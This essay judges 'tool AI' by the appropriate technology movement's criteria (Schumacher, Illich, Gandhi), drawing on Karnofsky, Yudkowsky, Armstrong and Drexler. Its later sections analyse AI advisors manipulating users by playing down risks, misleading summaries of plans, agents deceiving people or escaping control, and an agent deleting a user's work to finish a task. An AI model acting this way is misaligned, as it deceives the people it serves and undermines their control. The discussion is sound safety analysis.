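# Judging tool AI by the appropriate technology movement's criteria

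## The appropriate technology movement and the idea of tool AI

Appropriate technology means tools that fit the resources, skills and surroundings of the people who use them. The movement of the same name promoted such tools from the 1960s to the 1980s. Its members built windpumps, fuel-saving stoves, brick works and small hydroelectric plants, mostly for villages in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Peterson (2008), in *Appropriate Technology*, traces the movement to two related critiques of large-scale industrial technology, one about conditions in the industrial countries and the other about the effects of exporting their machines.

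Supporters of tool AI propose building capable AI systems that inform or assist people and leave the decisions to them, rather than agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction in 2012. Like the appropriate technology movement, he argued that people would do better with a technology that stops some way short of the most powerful one available.

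### Gandhi, Schumacher and the £100 workplace

Accounts of the appropriate technology movement usually start with Mohandas Gandhi and the charkha, the hand spinning wheel. Akubue, in *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries*, describes the wheel as Gandhi's ideal device, a technology that suited India and a symbol of freedom and self-reliance. Gandhi founded associations of spinners and of village industries to spread the practice. He also expected electricity, shipyards and ironworks to exist alongside village crafts, so long as heavy industry served the villages instead of ruining them. He objected to machines that concentrate power in a few hands and leave everyone else tending them.

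E. F. Schumacher, a German-born economist who worked for Britain's National Coal Board from 1950 to 1970, turned these thoughts into economics. His job fit poorly with his ideas, and Leonard (2022), in *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’*, traces both. In 1955 Schumacher spent three months in Burma assessing a development plan for the United Nations, and privately the plan horrified him. On visits to India in 1961 and 1962, he argued that goods from advanced factories in distant cities were destroying village production. Back in London, he was helping the Coal Board close pits and bring in coal-cutting machines. Miners who worked with those machines told interviewers that the hardest of the old labour had gone, but that they had lost their autonomy because the whole shift now had to serve the machine. Their accounts clearly illustrate the trade-off that worried Schumacher,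 in which work becomes less arduous but workers have less say in how it is done.

In *Small is Beautiful*, Schumacher (1973) asked scientists and engineers for methods and equipment that are cheap enough for virtually everyone to have, suitable for small-scale use, and compatible with the human need for creativity. He thought things would go wrong if any one of these three requirements were neglected.

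To count as cheap, a technology had to keep the average cost of a workplace at or below what an able industrial worker earns in a year. If such a worker earns $5,000, equipping a job should cost at most $5,000 on average. The limit was based on what workers could save. A worker who saves a month's pay every year can buy a workplace that costs one year's income after twelve years. If it costs ten years' income, the same worker needs 120 years, and ownership passes to whoever is already rich.

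Schumacher argued for small scale because human knowledge is patchy and relies on experiment far more than on understanding. He thought it wise to keep experiments small enough for nature to recover from them. He also claimed that small operations are less likely to do harm than large ones, however many there are. This claim is the weak step in his argument, because a thousand workshops that all copy the same mistake can do as much damage as one large factory.

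He thought creativity was perhaps the most important of the three. He believed work should occupy people's hands and judgement, and he objected to treating it as a chore that automation should abolish. He borrowed an example from the scholar Ananda Coomaraswamy to distinguish tools from machines. A carpet loom is a tool because it holds the threads taut while the craftsman's fingers do the weaving, whereas a power loom is a machine because it takes over the essentially human part of the work.

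Schumacher used the term "intermediate technology" for technology that would meet these requirements in a poor country, and he defined it by the cost of equipping one workplace. He symbolically called a poor country's traditional methods a £1 technology and a rich country's methods a £1,000 technology. (He estimated the real average in modern industry at about £2,000.) No village can save enough to move from the first to the second, and meanwhile the £1,000 technology destroys £1 workplaces faster than anyone can create modern ones. People who see only equipment they could never own often give up even the work they used to do. Schumacher wanted a £100 technology, far more productive than the old methods and far cheaper than modern equipment.

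Some early critics objected that the rich were withholding the best technology and fobbing the poor off with something outdated. Schumacher replied, rather brusquely, that this was the voice of people who were not in need. The economist Nicholas Kaldor raised a more damaging early objection, that the most modern machinery yields more output per unit of capital as well as per worker, in which case spreading scarce capital over many cheap workplaces makes a poor country poorer. Kaplinsky (2009), in *Schumacher Meets Schumpeter*, sets out the strong version of this view. High-wage countries made most of the improvements in technology, so the labour-intensive alternatives may be so far behind that they use both more capital and more labour for each unit of output.

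Schumacher answered that advanced machines in rural districts stood idle much of the time for lack of materials, transport and customers, so their rated productivity meant little. He added that an unemployed person produces nothing, and even poor equipment improves on that. He also claimed that costings for particular products in particular districts had always come out in favour of a well-chosen intermediate technology, though he gave no figures from them. The dispute probably has no general answer, since the best choice depends on the product and the district. Schumacher conceded that some goods need a sophisticated industry behind them. He also did not equate "intermediate" with "primitive". One of his examples was a new design of small oil refinery that handled 5,000 to 30,000 barrels a day at costs as low as those of much larger plants.

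### Illich's convivial tools and two watersheds

Ivan Illich, a social critic who worked at a research centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico, published *Tools for Conviviality* in the same year. Illich (1973) used the word "tool" for anything that people rationally design, including schools and factories as well as drills and brooms. He called a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can use it easily, as much or as little as they like, for purposes they choose. One person's use must also not stop another from using the tool equally, and nobody should need a certificate to use it or be obliged to use it.

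Illich's example was the telephone. Anyone with a coin could call whomever they liked to do business, declare love or pick a quarrel, and no official could decide what the call was about. Illich acknowledged that a telephone system is large and needs central administration, but for him conviviality did not depend on the level of technology. The same object can therefore pass Illich's test and fail Schumacher's requirement of small scale.

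Illich also had a theory of how useful tools become harmful. An institution passes a first watershed when people apply new knowledge to a clearly stated problem and can measure the gain. It passes a second when further growth does more harm than good, and by then a profession has taken over deciding what people need.

Medicine was his main case. He claimed that around 1913 a patient with one of the standard diseases first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. Simple things such as clean water, soap, aspirin and quinine did a great deal of good in those years. By the mid-1950s medicine was creating new illnesses, including drug-resistant infections. Doctors had extended their monopoly over more and more of everyday life, and mothers, aunts and friends found it almost impossible to look after their own sick.

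Illich did not insist on the exact years. His second watershed is harder to detect than the first, which shows up in measurable results such as lower infant mortality. For the second, he wanted to count illusion, loneliness, social control and prolonged suffering, but he admitted that no society has a measure for the total. People who agree on all the facts may therefore still disagree about whether a technology has passed its second watershed. Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for one form of the harm that follows the second watershed, in which a type of product becomes so dominant that people can no longer meet a need without it.

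### Four criteria from many lists

The movement never settled on a single list of criteria, and for a long time it didn't settle on a name either. Akubue records thirteen adjectives that writers have put before "technology", from "light-capital" to "liberatory". At a 1968 conference in Oxford, some participants objected that "intermediate" suggested something second-rate and covered only the economics and the engineering. "Appropriate" gradually replaced it.

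The lists also differ in substance. The United Nations Environment Programme's list, which Kaplinsky quotes from a 1979 work by Reddy, is entirely ecological: renewable energy, durable and recyclable goods, replenishable raw materials, low emissions, little waste and minimal disturbance of natural systems. Village Earth uses broader criteria, looking for technologies with good effects on productivity, the environment, income distribution, human development and the distribution of political power. Kaplinsky's own summary is closer to Schumacher. He describes appropriate technologies as labour-intensive, simple to operate and repair, gentle on the environment, and used to make goods for poor consumers at small scale. A sealed solar lamp that only its manufacturer can open would do well on the UN list but badly on Kaplinsky's, because its users couldn't repair it.

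User control, scale, repairability and non-dependence apply to software more easily than the other demands in this literature, because they concern the relation between a tool and its user, whatever the tool is made of.

The criterion of user control comes mainly from Illich, whose convivial tool serves purposes that the user chooses. Gandhi's dislike of machines that turn people into minders also supports it, as does Schumacher's third requirement, since a person who only feeds a machine has no room to create anything. In the chapter *Technology With A Human Face*, Schumacher also called his proposed technology "self-help technology" and "democratic or people's technology", though he was thinking as much about who can get the equipment as about who directs it.

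The scale criterion combines Schumacher's first two requirements, cost and size. He pointed out that the two are separable, since a small firm whose workplaces cost £2,000 each is as inappropriate in a poor district as a large firm whose workplaces cost the same.

Repairability is not one of the three requirements, but Schumacher treated it as a benefit of simplicity, because people can understand simple equipment and so can maintain and mend it on the spot. Illich complained that owners could no longer fix a modern car with pliers and a screwdriver. He blamed manufacturers' control over repairs and did not think cars had to be that way.

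The criterion of non-dependence goes back to Gandhi's idea of self-reliance. In the passages excerpted as *Intermediate Technology*, Schumacher asked that production use mainly local materials and serve mainly local use. Elsewhere in the book he argued more generally that every new need tends to make a person more dependent on outside forces, which nobody can control. Illich's worry about radical monopoly falls under this criterion too.

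Employment and ecology mattered at least as much to Schumacher as any of these, but they concern a technology's effects on a whole economy or landscape, which no user can check by handling the tool. Illich warned against applying any such criteria mechanically. He offered his as guidelines for a society to argue over, and was willing to accept some tools that failed them, as long as the balance favored tools that enlarge what people can do.

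### Growth and decline

Schumacher and a few associates founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group in London to turn the idea into equipment. Kaplinsky dates the founding to 1964 and Akubue to 1965, while the STEPS Centre's *Intermediate Technology Development Group (now Practical Action) formed* and Scott's *Practical Action* both give 1966. The Group's own timeline probably explains most of the disagreement. The Group, now called Practical Action, dates its founding to 1965, the year Schumacher argued for intermediate technology in the *Observer*, and its first operations, in a tiny office in Covent Garden, to 1966. This makes 1965 the safest date. Kaplinsky's 1964 may come from a Cambridge conference that year, where Schumacher presented the idea to other development economists.

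The Group began by providing information. In 1967 it published a guide to small-scale equipment, which sold 7,000 copies, and the next year volunteers started answering technical enquiries. It completed its first overseas project, in Zambia, in 1972. *Appropriate Measures*, by Jackie Brown and Philippe Mesly in Real Life, describes how egg producers there wanted affordable cartons made from waste paper. The smallest machine available was economical only if it made a million cartons a month, but the whole country needed about a million a year. The Group designed a machine that made a fraction of the usual number at a reasonable price.

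In the United States the movement drew on the counterculture and then on the energy crisis. In 1968 Stewart Brand launched the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a magazine of tools and information for people who wanted to live self-reliantly. Schumacher lectured across the country in 1975 and was invited to the White House. In 1976 California's governor, Jerry Brown, set up an Office of Appropriate Technology, and a National Center for Appropriate Technology opened in Butte, Montana. According to MPR (1977), *Small is Beautiful* had sold more than 300,000 copies by March 1977. Schumacher died later that year, on the way home from a lecture tour in Switzerland.

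*An Introduction to AT* (Greene, 1978), written near the movement's peak, quotes the editor of an appropriate technology newsletter, who had just described the movement as possibly "the most important revolution in human thought since the Renaissance". Opponents took it seriously too, enough that an association of American electric utilities had devoted a whole issue of its magazine to attacking one of the movement's main lines. By 1984, there were more than 1,000 appropriate technology organisations worldwide, according to Practical Action.

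The movement's end is harder to date. The political theorist Langdon Winner dated it to the evening of 4 November 1980, when Ronald Reagan won the American presidency. A reviewer in The New Atlantis thought this ludicrous. The figure for 1984 contradicts it as a claim about the whole world, as do the offices that the Group opened in Peru in 1985, in Zimbabwe and Sri Lanka in 1989 and in Bangladesh in 1990. It is more plausible as a claim about Washington's interest in alternative energy. Real Life describes a slower decline. Schumacher's death, the stigma of cheap tools and the market politics of the 1980s are all possible causes. The Group outlived the movement, had 300 staff in 2000 and took its present name in 2005.

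Kaplinsky judges that the movement had always been marginal. Appropriate technology may have been central to development specialists' concerns, he writes, but it reached only a small audience of charities and some aid agencies, and the people who allocated most of the money largely ignored it. The figures of a thousand organisations and 300,000 books measure enthusiasm for the movement, not how many villagers preferred the tools.

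### Karnofsky's tool and agent

Karnofsky drew his distinction in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the Institute assumed any powerful AI would be an agent. He thought it might just as well be a tool, and that a tool would be far safer.

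The definitions of a tool and an agent are two short programs with the same first step. The system uses its existing data set, D, to calculate which action, A, would give the highest value of some parameter, P. In the second step, an agent carries out A, while a tool reports the calculation in a form people can follow, including what A is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions also score well.

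Google Maps was Karnofsky's example of a tool. The software scores many possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result can change the settings to see another route, or ignore the suggestion. Karnofsky granted that any program's behaviour could be described as maximising something, but he argued that no such quantity actually drives Google Maps, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver into taking the route it shows.

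Some systems can run as either tools or agents. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it spoke its answers aloud, but it could have listed its best candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky believed that most software had a separable last step like this, and he expected more general AI to have one too, though he was not highly confident. In his account, a tool takes its data as given but can recommend collecting more if that would help. People might later let it skip particular stages of human review, once experience had shown that those stages worked as intended. It could also help improve itself through a process that stops after a set number of rounds.

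Eliezer Yudkowsky did not accept that this was a separate kind of AI. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* classified it under "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky had tried to distinguish tools from oracles. He read discussions of oracles as assuming a system with aims that people must either contain or design with great care, whereas a tool in his sense has no aims of its own.

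Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* criticized the second step of the program. A plan from a vastly superhuman system would consist of innumerable small moves, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and people could choose between plans only by reading the system's summaries. The system's designer must then specify what counts as a good summary, which Armstrong thought was about as hard as specifying good goals for an agent. For instance, if the test is whether people approve, a misleading summary of a terrible plan may pass. One early commenter replied that Karnofsky had something weaker and more transparent in mind, which seems a fair reading. The main question is how much of the reasoning a user can check. Nobody could check the plans Armstrong had in mind the way a driver can compare a suggested route with the map.

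### The same app, two verdicts

Brown and Mesly also begin with a mapping app, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Someone who wants to cross an unfamiliar town once, as fast as possible, should follow the app, while someone who expects to make the trip again and wants to learn the way may do better with a paper map, the street signs and the sun. The app is a clear example of a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because the driver still makes the decision. But the driver depends on a company for the software and data, cannot repair either, and may slowly lose the ability to navigate. Karnofsky's definition covers only what happens after the calculation. It leaves out cost, size, repair and ownership, which Schumacher and Illich focused on.

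Both proposals are also middle options. Schumacher's £100 technology stood between the methods villagers already had and the industrial plant that governments and aid agencies preferred. Tool AI stands between unaided human judgement and an agent that does the whole job. Each is meant to be a large improvement on what people have now, but something more powerful is also on offer. Schumacher complained that technology, unlike anything in nature, has no built-in limit. If he was right, some person or institution has to maintain the limit, even while others take the more powerful option.

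Schumacher and Karnofsky had different reasons for the limit. Schumacher was worried about poverty, idleness and degrading work, while Karnofsky was worried about software that deceives people or acts before anyone can stop it. A villager with a £100 machine had usually never had the chance to get a £1,000 one, but a company that settles for a tool may well be able to afford an agent.

Karnofsky's task is also harder than the movement's in practice, because a programmer can turn a tool AI into an agent by changing little more than one instruction. The calculation stays the same and only the last step changes, whereas a hand loom can't be turned into a power loom so easily. Early readers of Karnofsky's critique pointed this out, and added that people would want agents for their speed. Karnofsky replied that the remedy for a race to build agents was security measures to stop people from launching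 unsafe ones. The appropriate technology movement never had such measures. It relied on manuals, workshops and persuasion, and couldn't prevent a village that could afford a tractor from buying one.

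## How to put the movement's criteria to an AI system

Whether an AI system passes a criterion often depends on four choices the assessor has to make first: what to judge, which users to consider, which alternative to compare it with, and who should do the judging. It helps to make these choices in that order because each one narrows the next.

### Four choices to make first

Evgeny Morozov describes a useful test case in *The AI We Deserve* (Boston Review, 2024). He can't program, but he built a language-learning app in less than an afternoon by having ChatGPT write the code. The app combines three commercial AI services to produce short stories, with audio, full of the words he keeps forgetting. It once produced sixty stories in six languages in fifteen minutes. Illich would have approved, because Morozov chose the purpose himself and needed nobody's permission or training. But all three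 services charge fees, one of them $99 a month, and Morozov suspects that these fees, which venture capital subsidises, may not cover the energy costs.

An AI system has at least three layers: the model, which is the trained network that produces the answers; the product that people open on a screen; and the whole service, including its data centres, its supplier and the makers of its chips. An assessor should say which layer each verdict concerns, because the app does better on the criteria than the services behind it. User control often shows in the product's settings and off switch. Repairability also depends on whether anyone outside the company can alter the model, and judging dependence requires looking at the whole service.

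Tools simpler than AI systems also have layers. The Hot or Cool Institute's *Convivial Technology* contrasts an ordinary bicycle, which amateurs can ride, mend and adapt, with one in a networked hire scheme. The hire bicycle may have the same frame and pedals, but its rider probably needs a subscription, can't repair it without breaching a contract, and supplies data that other people profit from.

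The next step is to specify which users are being considered, because "the user" is usually too vague. Software that predicts when factory machines will break down has at least two kinds of user, the manager who plans around the forecasts and the mechanic who has to act on them. The manager may gain control of the work while the mechanic loses it. A system can also affect people who never use it, such as the patients of a doctor who consults one.

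An assessment should also compare the AI system with its alternatives. Schumacher's £100 technology made sense only in comparison with the £1 and £1,000 technologies. Willoughby (1990), in *Technology Choice*, his critique of the movement, gives the example of human waste, which a community can deal with through central sewers, neighbourhood recycling depots or compost toilets at home. All of these work, so the community can't choose between them on engineering grounds alone. The alternatives to an AI system should include the old way of doing the job, ordinary software, an agent that would take the job over, and a shared version of the same tool. Morozov wonders whether using his app is like driving a car where a train might do, since learners could reuse each other's stories instead of paying to generate new ones.

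Willoughby thought that assessments by technical elites, without people from the communities concerned, were probably counterproductive. He admired a project in Iriri, a village of about 120 people in the Solomon Islands, where the villagers and the Australian organisation APACE developed a small hydroelectric system together. It ran lights, freezers and small workshops, and the village did well compared with others in the region. Willoughby relied heavily on what the organisers told him and did not credit the turbine alone, so this is weak evidence that local participation caused the success. But it does suggest what local people may notice. Elsewhere in the Pacific, islanders had let loggers strip their land partly to pay for engine fuel, which an engineer comparing a turbine and a diesel generator by purchase price could easily have missed.

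### Fixed characteristics or fit to a context

Willoughby also thought the movement had confused two ways of defining "appropriate". The first, which he called the specific-characteristics approach, lists traits a technology must have, such as small size. The second, the general-principles approach, requires only that a technology fit its context, by which he meant the physical surroundings and the institutions, goals and habits of the people there at the time. He wanted to use lists of traits only where someone had clearly described the circumstances, and to define "appropriate" by fit in all other cases. He acknowledged that he was stipulating this definition and that the movement had never agreed on one.

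His best evidence concerns biogas digesters, which ferment cattle dung into gas. A. K. N. Reddy and his colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore found that small digesters, which would seem appropriate by almost any list of criteria, increased inequality in places with feudal patterns of land ownership. This was presumably because landowners had the cattle to supply the dung and poor peasants did not. The poor would have gained most from larger digesters that groups of peasants owned and ran together. Willoughby cites a 1978 film for this and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

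An AI checklist of "small, open-weight and offline" could go wrong in the same way. A model with these traits may meet all four criteria for an enthusiast with a good computer. In a rural clinic with no technician, the same model might run for years without anyone correcting its faults. A larger model that several clinics rented and supervised together might serve them better, though it would score worse on the checklist.

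Several writers have applied Schumacher or Illich to AI. In *Schumacher In The Age Of Generative AI*, Berry and Stockman (2024) tried to connect Schumacher's social theory of technology with generative AI. Most of the others start from Illich, and Meyers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*, shows most clearly what happens when someone assesses an AI system against a long list of traits. Meyers asked whether machine learning could have a place in the society the degrowth movement wants, one that no longer pursues economic growth.

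Meyers used a matrix that Andrea Vetter had built from Illich's ideas and from fieldwork with degrowth groups. Its five dimensions are relations between people, access, adaptability, effects on living things, and appropriateness to the context. Vetter crossed these with four levels: materials, production, use and infrastructure. Most squares contain pairs of opposites, such as "abstract" and "comprehensible", and the assessor decides which term in each pair better describes the technology. Meyers's test case was predictive maintenance, in which sensors continuously monitor factory machines and a trained algorithm issues an alert when a machine is likely to need repair. Vetter had designed the matrix mainly for physical products, so Meyers first had to decide what an algorithm's "materials" are, and settled on the sensors and servers.

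Meyers found three obstacles to conviviality. The first was complexity, since only a handful of companies can make the chips and workers can't understand or alter the algorithms. The second was environmental damage, from mining to electronic waste. The third was the size of the infrastructure, which leads many firms to rent cloud services from a few multinationals. A movement that accepted only convivial technologies would therefore have to reject machine learning. Meyers did not go that far, because Illich had wanted a balance between convivial and other tools. The article instead turns the failings into aims for designers, including open-source models, lower energy use and community-run servers.

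The diagnosis is plausible, but the method could hardly have produced a favourable verdict. Meyers recorded only the places where predictive maintenance contradicts the matrix, and many of the contradictions, such as rare earths in the electronics, apply to every computer. Meyers also dropped appropriateness as a separate dimension and tried to respect context by choosing an example from manufacturing. But manufacturing is a whole sector, and a car plant and a village bakery would need separate assessments. Meyers partly recognised the problem, noting that smartphones arguably fail the matrix too because their workings are hidden behind a screen, so either no digital technology is convivial or the concept needs adapting. A standard that every system fails can't help anyone choose between them, although, as Meyers suggests, people could still use the matrix to see which of two systems comes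 closer to meeting it.

Openness is another trait that is less reliable as a checklist item than it seems. Quinton and Stefani, in *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, propose that computer scientists use Illich's five threats as a design checklist: environmental damage, radical monopoly, concentration of power, excessive specialisation of people's work, and engineered obsolescence. They then consider a problem with Illich's favourite example, the telephone. The telephone system of the 1970s was closed, and its customers couldn't program it or build new services on it, whereas the internet allows both. Quinton and Stefani ask whether Illich was wrong or whether a closed system can be convivial if the service is simple enough. The second answer seems better, because a caller doesn't need to alter the exchange to decide whom to ring.

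Quinton and Stefani also point out that nobody has yet worked out how much speed and automation people can accept before losing their autonomy. They offer a research agenda for this problem but no thresholds. Illich had the same difficulty with his second watershed.

Fit has the opposite weakness of excluding too little, because a supplier who gets to describe the context can make almost any product fit it. Willoughby himself called the general-principles approach vacuous until someone translates it into specific terms for a particular place. The sensible compromise is to use user control, scale, repairability and non-dependence as headings, and have the people concerned write their own requirements under each. A clinic might require that any nurse can overrule a suggestion, that the monthly bill stays below a fixed sum, and that work can continue through a week without the internet. These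 requirements are fixed characteristics drawn from the clinic's circumstances.

The list also needs a date, because circumstances change and AI products can change within weeks. Willoughby noted that the people who choose a technology get slow and poor feedback on it, and that it may be too rigid to modify by the time they have spent the money.

### Two meanings of control

A hoe has no goals, so when Gandhi, Schumacher and Illich asked who controlled a tool, the answer could only be a person or a group, such as the user, the owner, the manufacturer or the state. People who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what humans intend, also ask whether the system itself pursues goals, and whether those are the goals its makers meant it to have.

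An AI system can be well aligned without being controlled by the people who work with it, and the reverse is also possible. A delivery company's scheduling agent may follow the company's instructions perfectly, and so raise no concern for alignment researchers, while the drivers have no say in their routes. A programmer may own the computer and every file of an open-weight model, yet an agent running on it may delete her work to finish a task.

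The word "autonomous" makes it easy to confuse technology that is out of human control with a machine that acts on its own. Writers on technology were using the phrase "autonomous technology" long before anyone sold AI agents, and Willoughby (1990) explains what they meant in a later chapter, *A Review of Plausible Criticisms*. Langdon Winner and the French social theorist Jacques Ellul meant that technical development as a whole had slipped out of human direction, not that any machine had a will. Ellul dismissed talk of a machine that lives and thinks as "infantile anthropocentrism". Willoughby agreed that artefacts cannot be absolutely autonomous, since people make them. In his view, technology escapes control when people set no limits on technical efficiency and let it override their other purposes.

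Willoughby's reasoning works for hoes and power stations but not for AI agents. People can lose control of software they wrote, as has happened with computer viruses. An assessor who took the movement's literature as a complete guide would never ask whether the system might work against the person using it. Still, Willoughby's demanding idea of human control is worth keeping. He held that people control a technology when they direct it by principles they arrived at independently of it, and that operating it by its own rules is not enough.

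Morozov's essay shows how close the two questions can be. He complains that AI researchers have equated intelligence with pursuing goals since the 1950s. This sounds like an alignment researcher's worry, but he objects to the people who set the goals, namely the corporations, government offices and military funders that wanted an efficient clerk. He therefore proposes a political remedy, which is to replace commercial services with public and shared infrastructure. Making the models more transparent or cheaper would not be enough for him.

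He contrasts the efficient clerk with a Stone Age wanderer described by the radio engineer Hans Otto Storm. The wanderer notices a stone that might do for a spearhead and, if the shaping goes wrong, finds another use for it. Illich wanted tools to serve purposes that people choose, and Storm's example adds the point that people often discover the purpose while handling the tool. This is a difficulty for bounded AI, because a system that discusses only approved subjects may be safer but leaves its users less room to find a use that its designers never thought of.

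### Why "tool" does not mean "convivial"

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, come close to merging the two questions. They argue that a system used as a tool can be convivial, and that one with "an agentic form that diminishes human autonomy" cannot. Taken literally, this leaves room for agents that do not diminish anyone's autonomy, but then the claim is nearly true by definition. In their policy advice, they drop the qualification and favour specialised tools over agents. Separately, they argue on safety grounds that agents may deceive people or escape their control, which would be a reason to avoid agents even if all of them were convivial.

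A system can have either property without the other. The table below applies three of Illich's tests: users need no certificate, nobody obliges them to use the tool, and it serves their purposes. The Hot or Cool Institute takes these tests from the scholar S. Samerski's reading of Illich.

| | Convivial | Not convivial |
|---|---|---|
| **Not an agent** | A small translation model on a laptop, which its owner opens when she likes | Predictive maintenance software that only issues alerts, in a factory where the mechanics can neither alter it nor ignore it |
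| **Agent** | A household assistant that handles paperwork, and that anyone in the house can interrupt, reverse or switch off | An agent that assigns tasks and deadlines to office staff who cannot refuse them |

The maintenance software is the difficult case for O'Neill and colleagues, who mention Meyers's study in their literature review. It is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, since it makes a forecast and people do the repairs. But Meyers found that such software can leave workers without the power to control or adapt it, and can make their employers dependent on outside experts. Removing agency from a system does not change who owns it or who understands it. O'Neill and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they also want AI companies to become non-profits under collective ownership.

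The convivial agent is the hardest example to find. Quinton and Stefani come nearest with a proposal for office software. People could interrupt or undo anything it did, learn the procedure from it, and eventually disconnect it without harming anyone. Ordinary office software follows a set procedure rather than choosing its own steps, so the household assistant in the table goes beyond their proposal. The assistant would also take some actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email that someone then reads. A thermostat is a simpler example that already exists. It acts repeatedly to reach a target temperature, and anyone in the room can turn it down. Nobody would call it an AI agent, but it shows that a device can act towards a goal without taking control away from people.

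The model that runs on a laptop is convivial only by Samerski's tests. Under Vetter's matrix, its chips and rare earths would count against it, and the whole convivial column might be empty. If it were empty, O'Neill and colleagues could say that no agent is convivial, but they would have to say the same of tools.

An assessor therefore needs to judge agency and conviviality separately. Banning agents would not help the mechanics, and an agent they were in charge of might still not do what they asked.

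### When designers fill in the checklist

Designers can answer every question honestly and still reach the wrong verdict. Willoughby explained this by distinguishing a technology's intrinsic end, which is whatever it is built to achieve, from its extrinsic end, which is the human purpose for which someone adopts it. An engineer who tests a device against its intrinsic end may correctly report that it works, while the people who bought it find that it doesn't serve their purpose.

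Suppose pupils use a homework helper to learn algebra, but it completes the exercises so well that they stop practising. The company that built it asks its own engineers to apply the four criteria. They correctly report that pupils can ask anything and reject any answer, that the helper is free and runs on an old phone, that the company fixes most faults within a day, and that pupils can download their work and leave whenever they like. The engineers have no reason to consider whether pupils still practise, because none of their answers depend on exam results. A teacher would think of this at once, and some of the pupils might too.

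Willoughby reported that standard methods of technology assessment often ruled out the movement's preferred options in advance, partly because assessors left out whatever they couldn't readily quantify. Assessors of an AI system can easily measure its response time, price per query and error rate. They will find it harder to measure whether a junior nurse feels able to overrule the system, though user control in a hospital may depend on it.

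The choice of criteria can also introduce bias. Willoughby listed eighteen issues that an assessment might cover, from capital cost to aesthetics and political bias, but did not weight them. A designer who can choose any six can usually find six that the product passes. The four criteria here are open to the same bias if the designer decides what counts as passing.

Willoughby compared choosing appropriate technology to tailoring. A tailor needs rules and patterns, but also has to measure the client, and measure again as the client ages. The equivalent for an AI system is to have users write down their requirements before they see the product's features, then watch them use it on real work for several weeks, including days when it gives wrong answers. Meyers similarly recommends that workplaces decide democratically how to use machine learning. But users also need specialists to tell them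 where their data goes and what a model might do in a new situation, because few can work this out themselves.

A weakness of the published verdicts on AI and conviviality is that none reports asking typical users of a particular system what they thought of it. Meyers, O'Neill and colleagues, and Quinton and Stefani all reasoned mainly from theory and other people's research. Morozov judged an app that he uses himself, but he is not a typical user, since he is a professional writer who is working on six languages.

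## User control: who decides and who can stop the system

A clinic may have a policy that any nurse can overrule an AI system's suggestions, but the nurses' control also depends on choices the designers made before the clinic bought the system. The designers decide what the system may output, whether it may act, and what limits apply to it. They and the clinic's managers also decide who approves its proposals and who can stop it.

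Three proposals for powerful but controllable AI differ on who decides and who can stop the system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes meeting the demand for AI with a large collection of task-specific services instead of one general agent. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Scientist AI, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers.

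| | Task-specific services | Ban on the triple combination | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it may output** | The result of one task, or several options with their costs and risks | Anything that suits its permitted use | A probability, or no answer |
| **Whether it may act** | Yes, within a defined task | Yes, with a numerical guarantee | Only through separate software |
| **What bounds it** | Its task, data, memory and computing power | A cap on computing power, and at most two of the three properties at a high level | Training that ignores the effects of answers, and a harm threshold |
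| **Who approves** | People choose the goals and the strategy | People make the important decisions | Designers define the harm and software applies the threshold |
| **Who can stop it** | People who monitor it | A person with a provable off switch, or whoever licenses the chips | A guardrail withholds risky answers |

### Advice and manipulation

A tool in Karnofsky's sense reports its best option and leaves the user to act. Drexler explains that whether the user really decides depends partly on how developers score the advice in training. If they score it by what happens in the world, the expected score is pV + (1 − p)V₀, where p is the probability that the user follows the advice, V is the value of the outcome if she does, and V₀ is the value if she doesn't. Whenever V is larger than V₀, a higher p raises the score, and the easiest way to raise p may be to play down a risk. Drexler would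 score only V, so that persuading the user to follow the advice doesn't raise the score.

For example, suppose an excellent treatment is worth 100 to a patient who accepts it, a mediocre one is worth 60, and refusing is worth nothing. An honest description of the excellent treatment persuades a fifth of patients, while a misleading description of the mediocre one persuades nine-tenths. Scoring by results favours the mediocre treatment by 54 to 20, whereas Drexler's method favours the excellent one by 100 to 60.

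The arithmetic is sound, but a developer who estimates V from past cases must account for differences between the people who accepted and those who refused. For example, a treatment that only healthy patients agree to will look better than it is. Drexler also warns that if companies compete on how much people like the advice, they will have a reason to build the persuasion back in.

He also prefers a set of options to a single recommendation, because people's aims rarely reduce to one number. The system would discard any option that another beats on every count, and the client would choose among the rest.

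Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a harder problem in 2012, in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Explaining a plan is itself an action that affects the user. To explain a plan well, a very capable system would need a model of what the user believes, and would choose an explanation by predicting how it would change those beliefs. The developers would then have to specify what counts as a good explanation, the same difficulty Armstrong found with summaries. One reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and the answer met the request because the patient's death ended the disease at no cost. If the developers reward good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, a useful falsehood can score well, and if they reward happiness,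 advice to take drugs can too.

Yudkowsky also doubted that users could check the answers. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted. Asking for plans that people can understand raises again the problem of choosing explanations. He called the instruction to suggest things and not do them "just more English", because nobody had turned it into mathematics that a programmer could test.

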